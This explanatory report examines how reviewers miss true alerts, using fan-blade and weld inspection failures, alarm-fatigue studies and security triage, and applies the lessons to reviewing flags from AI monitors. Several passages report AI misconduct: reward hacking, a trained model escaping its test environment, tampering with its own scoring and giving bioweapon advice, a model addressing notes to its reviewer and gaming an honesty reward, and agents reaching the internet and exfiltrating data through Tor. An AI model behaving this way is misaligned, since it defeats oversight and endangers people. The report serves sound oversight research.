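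Paint was a reasonable first guess, because loose paint does produce false spots. It was also easy to test, since the procedure allowed technicians to strip the blade, repaint it and repeat the inspection. A spot caused by paint should then vanish or move, while one caused by a crack should reappear in the same place. The procedure also told inspectors to send any blade they could not clearly evaluate to a process engineer, who could order ultrasonic or X-ray tests, but an inspector who was confident in the wrong explanation had no reason to do so.

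Comparing the 2015 image with the one from 2010 could have tested the paint explanation. Technicians apply the paint as part of each inspection, so paint could explain both spots only if two separate coats had failed in the same area, the second worse than the first. A growing crack is a simpler explanation. The NTSB does not mention anyone comparing the two images in 2015, and it records a later finding that the 2015 indication should have led to rejection.

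The inspector who passed the blade in 2015 had worked for Pratt & Whitney for more than 34 years and was a lead inspector, but his training in thermal acoustic imaging was about 40 hours on the job with the other shift's inspector, who had learned it from the engineers who developed it. Certification in eddy current testing requires 40 hours in a classroom and 1,200 hours of practice, and ultrasonic testing requires 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney could avoid such requirements because it still classified thermal acoustic imaging as a new and emerging technology, although it had introduced the method about ten years earlier and had inspected more than 9,000 blades with it. The company offered a course but did not let either inspector attend, because it wanted them to work through a backlog of blades.

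The inspectors often saw false images in the inspection room. On summer afternoons, sunlight through the large windows left ghost images on the scans. The camera also picked up the body heat of workers who came in from the hot shop floor to cool off. After the accident, the company tinted the windows, put up screens and installed flashing lights to warn people that an inspection was under way.

The inspectors also had no way to learn which of their judgements were right. Rejected blades went to an engineer, and the 2015 inspector said he never heard whether they had turned out to be cracked. Blades marked "paint" went back into engines without further checks, so a crack mistaken for paint could be found only at a later inspection or when the blade broke.

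The NTSB named the classification as the probable cause because it had allowed the company to go without formal training and certification. The board listed the lack of feedback as a contributing factor. Metallurgists traced the crack to a region of microtexture, a cluster of similarly oriented grains, in metal that otherwise met its specification.

### United 328: a second look at the same images

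After that failure, Pratt & Whitney reviewed the stored images of all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected. One blade, last inspected in April 2016, had faint indications that the reviewers judged harmless.

It broke in February 2021, about five minutes after another United 777 had left Denver for Honolulu. The engine caught fire, and both extinguisher bottles failed to put it out. Debris came down over about 40 acres, including a public park, and damaged a house and a vehicle. The crew landed 24 minutes after take-off, and again nobody was hurt.

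According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023), the software had marked two low-level indications close to where the crack began. In 2016, the inspector classed them as "extraneous" and concluded that they probably came from noise in the camera's sensor or loose grit inside the blade. The procedure at the time required either a second inspection with fresh paint or a team review for such indications. NTSB found no evidence that either took place.

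A second inspection would have tested both explanations. Sensor noise differs from one recording to the next, so it should not produce the same two spots twice. Loose grit might stay in place or shift as technicians handled the blade. If the spots had returned, the company could have used ultrasonic or X-ray testing.

The crack probably already extended at least 1.6 mm from its starting point when the inspector looked at the images during the 2016 inspection. From marks on the broken surface, metallurgists estimated that the crack had taken 3,150 flights to spread from 1.6 to 5.1 mm, and the blade had made only 2,979 flights since that inspection.

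The review after the 2018 accident was a weak check because it used the same images, and looking at a recording again doesn't add information if a faint spot in it is ambiguous. The reviewers did have good reason to be more suspicious than the 2016 inspector, since a blade had just failed after someone misjudged a similar indication. They could also have noticed, without any skill in reading thermal images, that the required follow-up was missing from the file. The NTSB reports only that they accepted the earlier interpretation.

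Pratt & Whitney had meanwhile revised its procedure and added more detailed examples of acceptable and rejectable indications. After the second accident, US regulators grounded the affected aircraft until every blade had gone through thermal imaging again. The company cut the interval between these inspections from 6,500 flights to 1,000 and added an ultrasonic test, which can detect cracks too small for thermal imaging, every 275 flights.

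### Duane Arnold: what the old scans contained

In February 2007, inspectors at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa found cracks in two welds that connected pipework to the reactor vessel. Each crack was about 150 mm long, in a wall about 28 mm thick. The cracks extended through 74% and 55% of the wall, according to Cumblidge's 2013 presentation for the NRC, *Notable Failures in Nondestructive Testing*. Earlier examinations had reported no cracks.

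Accounts of those examinations differ. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Inspections*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says both welds were examined in 1999 and again in 2005. But Matthew Mitchell, an NRC branch chief, told an NRC advisory committee in March 2007 that inspectors had examined only one of them in 2005. NRC's *Duane Arnold 2Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) supports Mitchell, since the plant confirmed that it had not used the 2005 procedure and equipment on any other weld. The weld examined in 2005 had the shallower crack, and nobody had examined the other weld for about eight years.

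Once the plant's staff knew where the cracks were, they went back to the old recordings and believed they could see signs of them. A faint echo is much easier to pick out when the reader knows its position, which weakens their finding as evidence. NRC therefore requested the files and had Pacific Northwest National Laboratory assess them independently. The agency released the laboratory's work in July 2007 as *Receipt of Report On PNNL Review Of Ultrasonic Data*. Six years later, Cumblidge reported that evidence of the flaws was present in 1999 and low-quality evidence in 2005, but that the inspectors made no call either time.

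It is less clear whether anyone noticed those echoes and dismissed them. Lochbaum writes that inspectors had mistaken them for something else, such as noise or backscatter. Cumblidge, whose presentation Lochbaum was describing, does not mention this. Neither does Mitchell, and it is not in NRC's finding. An analyst may have overlooked the echoes. In that case Duane Arnold was a miss rather than a false dismissal, because nobody decided to dismiss them.

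Cumblidge also distinguishes the two kinds of failure, listing Duane Arnold under poor use of inspection procedures and giving the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as his example of "rationalizing away" a defect. In 2000, rusty streams were plainly visible on the lid of Davis-Besse's reactor vessel. The owner assumed water had leaked onto the lid from above and restarted the reactor. Two years later, workers found that reactor water leaking through the lid had corroded a football-sized hole in it.

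At Duane Arnold, inspectors skipped the check on scan quality. In 1999, the raised bead on top of the weld kept the probe from covering the whole joint, and the procedure had not passed a blind qualification test. By 2005, the plant had removed the bead and adopted a qualified procedure capable of finding the crack, but the inspectors used an unsuitable couplant, the liquid or gel that carries sound from the probe into the metal. The plant also reported that the automated probe had lifted away from the pipe near the crack, at the very bottom of the weld, and produced an intermittent signal.

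Cumblidge concludes that the inspectors should have scanned the weld again. The NRC recorded a violation because the contracted analyst had accepted the examination without adequate contact between the probe and the weld, but it did not formally cite the plant. Because of the poor contact, the lack of a clear crack echo was little evidence that the weld was sound, just as it is little evidence of sound rail when a tester checks beneath a shallow crack.

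The cracked weld from the 2005 examination stayed in service for one more operating cycle. The owner, FPL Energy Duane Arnold (2007), then asked NRC to approve weld overlays (layers of new metal around the outside of a joint) for both welds. NRC rated the 2005 failure as very low in safety significance. The plant calculated that the pipe would have kept its required safety margin even with a crack through the wall and more than a quarter of the way around the pipe. The largest actual crack took up about 5% of the cross-section.

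The plant also concluded from the old scans that the cracks had not grown much. This made a break seem less likely, but it would also mean that the inspectors in 1999 and 2005 had failed to report cracks that were already large.

The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to review their old recordings. Mitchell wanted them to look for poor probe contact and for supposedly buried flaws that might reach the surface. They can do this only where inspectors kept the data. At North Anna in 2012, inspectors using a manual probe missed at least five cracks in a steam generator weld. Manual inspections often leave only the inspector's notes to review.

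### Anthropic: flagged training environments

Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward if an automatic scoring system marks the attempt as successful. The task, the simulated surroundings and the scoring make up an environment. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Automated monitors check environments for such faults, and a person decides whether each flagged environment is faulty.

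The wrong dismissals mentioned earlier, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, happened at this last step.

The workload had been growing for months, and by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and environment owners tested and repaired their work. During the freeze, the company flagged problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and faulty settings in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those environments only after repairs.

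If about a tenth of the environments really were faulty, reviewers had much less reason to expect false alarms than people who review transcripts. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of faulty environments and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 environments, it would flag 90 faulty ones and 90 sound ones, so half its flags would be true. In the earlier example with ten true cases in a million transcripts, fewer than one flag in a thousand was true. A reviewer who moved from transcripts to environments and still expected almost every flag to be false would dismiss far too many. Anthropic has not said whether anything like this happened.

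Anthropic has also not published the number of wrong dismissals, the reasons reviewers gave or the evidence they examined. Readers therefore cannot identify which check was skipped, although they can for the fan blades. Anthropic wrote in August that it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but it did not describe the old or new criteria. It also expected to work more closely with environment owners to make its flags more precise.

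In one experiment, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

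The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it doesn't show the effect of a few wrongly dismissed environments among mostly sound ones. Anthropic suspects that gaps in its quality control may have contributed to the summer's incidents on the open internet, but it has not traced any incident to an environment that a reviewer dismissed. The monitors never flagged some flawed environments, so better decisions about flags would not have stopped those.

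The company had acted on a similar warning earlier in the year. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, including in code comments, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Although the notes would have been easy to ignore, staff discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a point before the model picked up the habit.

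### How far the cases match

Reviewers seem likely to dismiss a real fault when they have a benign explanation ready, nobody looks for evidence for that explanation, nobody asks why the signal keeps returning, and the backlog is growing. Of these cases, United 1175 is the only one in which all four conditions are documented.

| | Benign explanation | Evidence for that explanation | Earlier sign in the same place | Pressure of volume |
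|---|---|---|---|---|
| United 1175 | Paint | None recorded | Yes, five years before | Backlog of blades |
| United 328 | Camera noise or grit | None recorded | None reported | None reported |
| Duane Arnold | None in NRC's account | Not applicable | Yes, for the weld scanned twice | None reported |
| Anthropic | Monitor error | Not published | Not published | Faults outpaced staff |

The explanations were tempting because they were often true. Paint comes loose, grit collects inside hollow blades, and monitors flag environments that have no fault. But a weld inspector needs a positively identified cause before dismissing an echo, and the 2015 inspector had only named paint as a possible one. The record contains no observation of a fault in the paint. The 2016 conclusion was weaker still, because it offered two causes, and an inspector who had established the cause would not have needed a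 second.

A repeated signal can count for or against a dismissal, depending on whether the cause the inspector proposed would have survived whatever changed between the two inspections. An old record of the same echo supports a benign explanation such as a weld root or coarse grains. But if the inspector blamed the paint and the area was then repainted, a second signal counts against that explanation, because the fresh paint should not fail in the same area. For a flagged training environment, the equivalent would be a second flag raised after the owner had supposedly fixed the fault, or by a monitor that works differently.

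The evidence that volume caused the errors is indirect. The NTSB mentions the backlog because it kept two inspectors out of a course, and doesn't claim that the 2015 inspector hurried. Anthropic describes the strain on its review system and the wrong dismissals in the same account, but doesn't explicitly connect them. The next section covers experiments on attention, which provide better evidence.

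### How often a dismissal is right

Investigators studied these decisions because something went wrong. When an inspector correctly attributes a warm spot to paint, there is no accident to report, so a collection of accidents makes dismissal look more dangerous than it usually is.

By January 2023, Pratt & Whitney had confirmed cracks in 17 blades, and another three had broken off in service. These 20 known cracked blades were about 0.2% of the 9,606 whose records it had reviewed after the first accident. Suppose, for illustration, that one blade in twenty, or about 480, had shown a questionable spot, including all 20 cracked blades. An inspector who recorded all 480 spots as paint would have been correct for 460 of them, or 96%. That accuracy would make the habit seem justified, even though the inspector would have missed every crack.

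Inspectors also made correct calls under the same conditions as the wrong ones. The same two inspectors, with the same 40 hours of training and lack of feedback, examined many other blades, and thermal imaging identified seven of the cracked ones before the ultrasonic test was introduced. Finding out how much the training or the backlog mattered would require comparing wrong dismissals with correct ones made under similar conditions. Neither NTSB report contains that comparison, and the agency's conclusions about cause are expert judgements on single accidents.

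By the same date, the new ultrasonic test had produced indications in 102 blades. NTSB reports that Pratt & Whitney had cut up 15 of them and found cracks in nine. The company had prioritized the blades whose signals looked most like cracks, so the 60% rate among those 15 can't be applied to the other 87. On these figures alone, anywhere from 9 to 96 of the 102 blades could have been cracked.

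## What many benign alerts do to reviewers

When someone dismisses a true alert after seeing hundreds of false ones, people tend to call it "alert fatigue". The phrase covers at least four effects, which have different causes:

| Effect | Cause | Typical mistake | Main evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare targets | True cases seldom appear | Calling a true case benign, or stopping the search too early | Students, the public, radiologists, airport screeners |
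| Distrust | Earlier alarms were mostly false | Ignoring a true alarm or responding late | Student pilots, air traffic controllers |
| Over-reliance | An automated aid is usually right | Accepting the aid's errors | Trainee inspectors, pilots, mammogram readers |
| Overload | Alarms arrive faster than people can examine them | Giving some alarms no real examination | Refinery and gas plant operators |

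Separating these effects helps because a remedy for one can worsen another. If a company makes its monitor more accurate to win back reviewers' trust, the reviewers may check its output less. None of the studies behind the table tested people who review AI transcripts, so applying their findings to transcript review means reasoning from similar tasks.

### Missing what seldom appears

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated X-ray images of baggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and later experiments found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

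This could happen because people become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably, and professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

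When targets are rare, a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible does better with a higher threshold. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless items and another for targets, with equal widths and peaks two standard deviations apart. With the threshold midway between the peaks, the reviewer catches 84% of targets and wrongly reports 16% of harmless items, so 84% of all decisions are right. If only one item in ten is a target, raising the threshold by 1.1 standard deviations gives the most right decisions. The reviewer is then right 93% of the time but misses 54% of targets instead of 16%.

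If a miss is nine times as bad as a false call, the best threshold is back at the midpoint. A company that scores its reviewers by the share of decisions they get right counts both errors equally, which encourages reviewers to miss rare cases.

The average shift of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that less striking results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared 2 to 5% of the time, which would be frequent for AI flags. In the earlier example with ten true cases in a million transcripts, 1.4% of flags were true after the second-stage filter and 0.09% before it. Someone who read 50 flags a week would see a true one about every ten days with the filter and about twice a year without it.

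*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but when the target was one of 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they spotted it only 27% of the time. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players had hardly ever seen those 30 items. Flag reviewers are similarly unfamiliar with the most serious kinds of misconduct.

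The threshold rose more in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right, probably because nearly all the feedback was that there was nothing to find. Flag reviewers seldom learn so quickly whether a dismissal was correct, so the laboratory results may overstate how much their threshold rises.

Without feedback, people can drift in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people began to put milder examples into a category as clear examples of it became rare. A reviewer who has seen no serious misconduct for months might start to escalate trivial cases. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback has mostly weakened or removed the usual bias without reversing it.

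Most attempted remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including slowing people down and having two people search together, and that only one improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the ordinary work, but it also increased false alarms.

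Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list later failed attempts to reduce this effect. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. The evidence on having two people search is mixed. Becker and colleagues reduced misses among 102 students by adding trials with known answers and feedback. For 50 students, these trials all contained targets and were scattered through the task, much like seeded cases. The other 52 did the added trials in a single block, where half the trials contained targets, and improved about as much.

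Taylor and colleagues, whose work Becker and colleagues also describe, removed the prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target instead of deciding whether a target was present. People then pick something in every image, so Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target. The prevalence effect returned at that step. The rarity of real problems may therefore affect reviewers less when they rank flags by how suspicious they look than when they close them, but somebody still has to decide which flags to close.

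Some misses may be simple lapses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of answering "no" and respond before they have looked properly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A log of closed flags would not show whether a reviewer's mind had wandered or the reviewer had read carefully and wanted more evidence.

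### Distrust after false alarms

People who hear many false alarms may stop believing the true ones. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed events mainly reduce reliance. A reviewer with too little compliance dismisses true flags. Companies can also rely on a monitor too much and never look at the transcripts it did not flag.

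In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a task similar to flying while a display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became less trustworthy, the students complied with them less often, as expected, but their flying improved. They seem to have shifted some of their attention from the alerts to flying, which needed it. A flag reviewer with no other task would get no such benefit from ignoring flags.

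Working air traffic controllers did not show the same loss. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities, each warning that two aircraft might come too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

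The records also show that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. This probably explains much of the result, because they were already watching the aircraft and could judge each alert against what they saw. A flag reviewer usually has no reason to open a transcript until a monitor flags it. The comparison also covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect, and about half of the alerts were true.

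*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system whose proportion of false alerts is closer to that of AI monitors. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months and classified 313 as false, which is 99.4%, although the abstract gives 99.9%. The controllers received about one alert a day, so they had little reason to feel overloaded. But two true alerts are far too few to measure whether controllers had stopped believing the alerts. A company with very few true flags would have the same difficulty detecting distrust among its reviewers.

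### Accepting an aid's mistakes

In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) tested whether 70 trainee inspectors would catch an automated aid's mistakes. The trainees received seven eddy current images of welds, which contained 36 real indications, and had to check them against a report that supposedly came from evaluation software. Bertović had put seven errors in the report: three missed indications, two wrong sizes and two false calls. Half the trainees read that the software was almost always correct, and the other half that it was not always correct.

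This description made no measurable difference to how the trainees rated the software. On average, they accepted 3.8 of the seven errors, including 1.75 of the three missed indications, and every trainee accepted at least one error. Bertović also recorded what 44 of them did on screen. The procedure required them to zoom in on each indication and measure it, but only 57% zoomed in on all 36 and 39% measured them all. Trainees who accepted two or three of the missed indications had zoomed in much less often than those who accepted one or none.

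Trainees who caught an error early in the task accepted 2.9 errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who caught their first error later. Finding a mistake may have made them more wary, or more careful trainees may have caught the first error sooner and then more of the others.

Checking slightly improved detection. The report listed 91% of the real indications, and the trainees raised this to 94%. But they reduced the share of indications sized correctly from 94% to 86%, because about 71% of trainees changed at least one size that was already right. Bertović suspects they misunderstood or misapplied the measuring rule.

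It is hard to say how much the software contributed to the misses, because nobody examined the same images without its report. The participants were also trainees with no experience evaluating this kind of data. The supposed software was wrong on 18% of items, so its errors should have been easier to notice than those of a good product.

Other studies that Bertović reviews did compare people with and without an aid. Skitka and colleagues gave non-pilots a flight simulation in which an aid monitored the aircraft's systems. The detection rate was 59% for those with the aid and 97% for those without it. Alberdi and colleagues tested experienced mammogram readers on 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The aid correctly marked 10 cancers, marked the wrong place for 11 and missed 9. Readers with the aid found fewer of the wrongly marked and unmarked cancers than readers without it. Real aids do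 much better than that one, and radiologists normally have other information and can discuss a case with colleagues.

Experience may not protect people from this effect. In a study of professional pilots, those with more experience were less likely to notice problems that the automation had failed to report. Errors can also be harder to catch when an aid is more reliable. Bertović cites an experiment in which people detected fewer of an automated system's failures as its reliability rose from 35% to 95%.

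People can also trust an aid too little. In studies of military target detection, between 55% and 84% of participants underused an aid after seeing it fail. Bertović's trainees made both kinds of mistake, and those who accepted more of the software's errors were not noticeably less likely to wrongly change its correct results. A company therefore can't assume that telling reviewers to be sceptical will fix over-reliance, because they may challenge correct results instead of errors.

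In another of Bertović's experiments, participants checked results that supposedly came from another person. Some believed this person had years of experience, but they checked no less carefully than the others. Both groups generally improved on the results. The results contained 13 errors, and Bertović thinks the work was poor enough for the checkers to realise they had to make up for it.

Flag reviewers are most at risk of relying too much on a tool when they work from its summary, as Anthropic's researcher partly did in early 2026. If the summary omits the harmful step, the reviewer has the same problem as a trainee whose report omits an indication, and can find the omission only by opening the transcript.

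### When software screens the scans first

An inspector who starts from a list of suspect places picked out by software is doing much the same job as someone reviewing flags from an AI monitor. Bertović's 2016 review cites programs that detected 94% of flaws in ultrasonic data, 98.5% in radiographs and 99% in eddy current data. Those flaws were artificial and had simple shapes, and detection rates can be lower for real ones. Bertović returned to the subject in a 2025 talk, *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, which also covered artificial intelligence.

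Inspectors can find flaws the software missed only if they still see all the data. Suppose the software marks 94% of flaws, and an inspector who checks the whole scan finds 42% of those it missed, as Bertović's trainees did with the three missing indications. If the inspector also accepts every correct mark, together they detect 96.5% of flaws. If the inspector sees only the marked places, they detect at most 94%. But showing only the marked places saves much more time, because most of a scan contains no flaw.

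To measure the effect on misses, researchers would need to test the same flaws with the inspector alone, the software alone and both together. They should also record the time. Bertović measured the software alone and the trainees with its report, but not the trainees alone. The data also came from eddy current tests, so the results are only a rough guide to ultrasonic inspection. Reporting the software's accuracy and the hours it saves does not show whether inspectors miss more flaws when they use it.

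### More alarms than anyone can examine

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and flammable liquid built up in the plant. About five hours later, a pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

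Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated the explosion. Its information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* says two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before it, or one every 2.4 seconds. An operator could hardly have read each alarm in that time, let alone worked out which ones mattered.

Besides the alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The control screens also did not give operators an overview of the process. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false reading from the valve.

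The best-known guidance on alarm rates is EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, it says an operator should receive on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 also treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage.

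Alarm rates at plants can far exceed these targets. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators normally had to deal with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. Investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 that the EEMUA rate would allow.

Averages can also hide problems. Hills compared alarm records from two companies with the industry standards and found that alarms that repeat very often distort the measurements. The rule that produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts in Intezer's data could similarly distort a count of AI-related alerts. Fixing that rule would sharply reduce the total without changing how analysts handled other alerts.

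At the EEMUA rate, a reviewer would get 48 flags in an eight-hour day, so the 500 flags left by the filter in the earlier example would take about two weeks. But the benchmark is for interruptions to somebody running a plant, and it doesn't measure how long a person needs to read a transcript. HSE's criterion is easier to transfer. Its *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should have time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. A company could check whether its reviewers have that time, and whether anyone has decided what they should do about the flags.

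Most flags that people review after the event can wait, unlike refinery alarms, so too many flags will produce a backlog unless managers press reviewers to read faster. A company can also protect its reviewers by sending them very little, as Anthropic did with about 50 runs a week. The reviewers then have time to read, but the company depends on its automated filters for everything else.

### What security analysts report

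Among the professionals in these studies, security analysts do the work most like flag review. They work in a security operations centre, deciding which alerts from a company's computers indicate real attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produced a great many false positives, which people had to check by hand. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

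Analysts attributed most of these supposed false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alerts with a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool might correctly report that someone copied many files at night, when that person was an employee making a backup. In weld inspection, the equivalent is a geometric indication.

A company can't remove benign triggers just by making its detector more accurate. Analysts need to know what is normal for the organisation, such as who makes backups and when. They may ignore an alert once they know its usual explanation, which saves time, but an attacker who copies files when backups normally run could then go unnoticed. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms that are easier to interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions.

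Researchers disagree about how much harm false positives do. Kokulu and colleagues argued in 2019 that false positives had no significant impact on the security centres they studied. Both studies rely heavily on practitioners' accounts of their work, and analysts may never learn of attacks they overlooked.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups of participants who judged whether simulated alarms were true or false. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were. The group with more false alarms had a 40% longer median time and a 47% lower median precision. The share of true alarms that participants recognised did not differ significantly between the groups.

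The higher share of false alarms could by itself have lowered precision, even if people judged each alarm equally well. Suppose an analyst confirms 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. If half the alarms are false, the analyst's precision is 80%. If 86% are false, it is 39%, about half as high. The experiment therefore shows that more false alarms slowed people down, but gives no clear evidence that they made people worse at recognising true ones. It tested a much milder imbalance than AI reviewers face, and in a short session participants have little chance to become bored or cynical.

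Analysts can also make the right decision without understanding the alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann and colleagues (2026) asked 12 security staff to judge real alarms and explain their decisions. The staff were right 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification. The percentage is rough with only 12 people, but the gap between decisions and explanations matters for flag review. A reviewer who closes benign flags for the wrong reasons will usually be right, as the inspectors who blamed paint on fan blades probably were. If a company records only the decision, it can't tell whether the reviewer understood the flag or guessed correctly.

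## Running the review queue

A company can check its reviewers only if they record more than their decisions. A small team could run the procedure below, and an outsider could audit it. It assumes that a monitor and a filter have already run and that more flags remain than anyone can read.

1. Group flags that seem to share a cause.
2. Rank the groups by how much harm they could involve and how likely that harm is. Mark whatever falls below the reading cutoff as unread, not as benign.
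3. Give each flag above the cutoff a deadline. If it passes, the flag goes to a manager and stays open.
4. Dismiss a flag only with a named benign cause, backed by evidence that the monitored system could not have written.
5. Send anything still unexplained to a second reviewer, who reads the evidence before the first reviewer's opinion.
6. Record the decision, the reason, the evidence and the versions of the monitor and filter.
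7. Tell the reviewer, the monitor's developers and the owner of the flagged system how the case turned out.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a whole procedure like this. The support for each step comes from inspection trials, incidents at AI companies and arithmetic.

### Grouping flags by cause

Anthropic counts four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models reached the open internet. Four of those runs belong to one incident, in which a model attacked the same target each time it ran the same test. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had left internet access open in each. A team that treated the seven runs as unrelated flags would have repeated much of the investigation and might have missed the common fault.

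Flags can also be grouped by behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a batch of milder cases into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Grouping by behaviour helps a company see a model's habits, but grouping by cause is more useful for clearing a queue, because one explanation may resolve every flag in the group.

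A reviewer who reads a few flags in a group and closes the rest may miss a real problem. Suppose a nightly clean-up job produces 120 flagged runs, and in one of them the agent also deletes something outside its folder. A reviewer who reads three runs at random has a 2.5% chance of picking that one. It is safer to have software test the group's explanation on every run, by comparing the run's deletions with the folder the user authorised. Any run that doesn't fit the explanation leaves the group and is read separately.

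### Fifty readings for 507 flags

In the running example, about 507 flags remain after the second-stage filter, and 7.2 of them are true. Suppose they arrive in one week and the team can read 50, which is about how many runs Anthropic's researchers review each week. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or roughly 46 a week, from tens of millions of internal coding runs. Staff reviewed the alerts, and many came from deliberate red-teaming.

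If the team picks 50 flags at random, it can expect to find 50 × 7.2/507, or about 0.7 true cases. If it ranks the flags first and reads the top 50, and the ranking puts 70% of the true cases there, it will find about 5 in the same reading time.

The 70% is an assumption, and Anthropic has not published an equivalent figure for the summarising tool that picks out runs for its researchers. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues describe include a priority score for human review. These assessments agreed with a stronger classifier more often on high-priority conversations than on the rest, which is encouraging but doesn't show how well the score would order a queue.

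If the reviewers also wrongly dismiss one in five of the true cases they read, the ten cases in the original million transcripts fare like this:

| Stage | True cases lost | True cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not flag them | 1 | 9 |
| The filter discards them | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| They rank below the top 50 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| A reviewer dismisses them | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The team loses the most true cases in the part of the queue that nobody reads. If it read 100 flags instead of 50, and the top 100 held 85% of the true cases, it would act on 4.9 true cases instead of 4.0. Training the reviewers to make no mistakes would achieve about the same.

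The ranking should account for harm as well as probability. A flag with a 2% chance that an agent published customers' passwords should come before one with a 30% chance that an agent overwrote somebody's draft.

It is also worth keeping about five of the 50 places for flags chosen at random from below the cutoff. Over a year, reviewers would read 260 of these flags and find about one true case if the ranking works as assumed, or about four if it is no better than chance. This is a weak test of the ranking, but the ranking can't bias it because the flags are chosen at random.

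### Deadlines for acting and for deciding

On 28 July 2026, a security alert at the UK AI Security Institute showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every evaluation run and isolated the machines. They spent the following hours and days reviewing all the runs.

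The institute acted long before it had a full explanation, which is right when a system is still running. A company that has to explain an incident quickly may do it badly. Anthropic says its wish to disclose the internet incidents promptly constrained the July analysis that it later withdrew. Each flag therefore needs an early deadline for limiting damage and a later one for deciding what happened.

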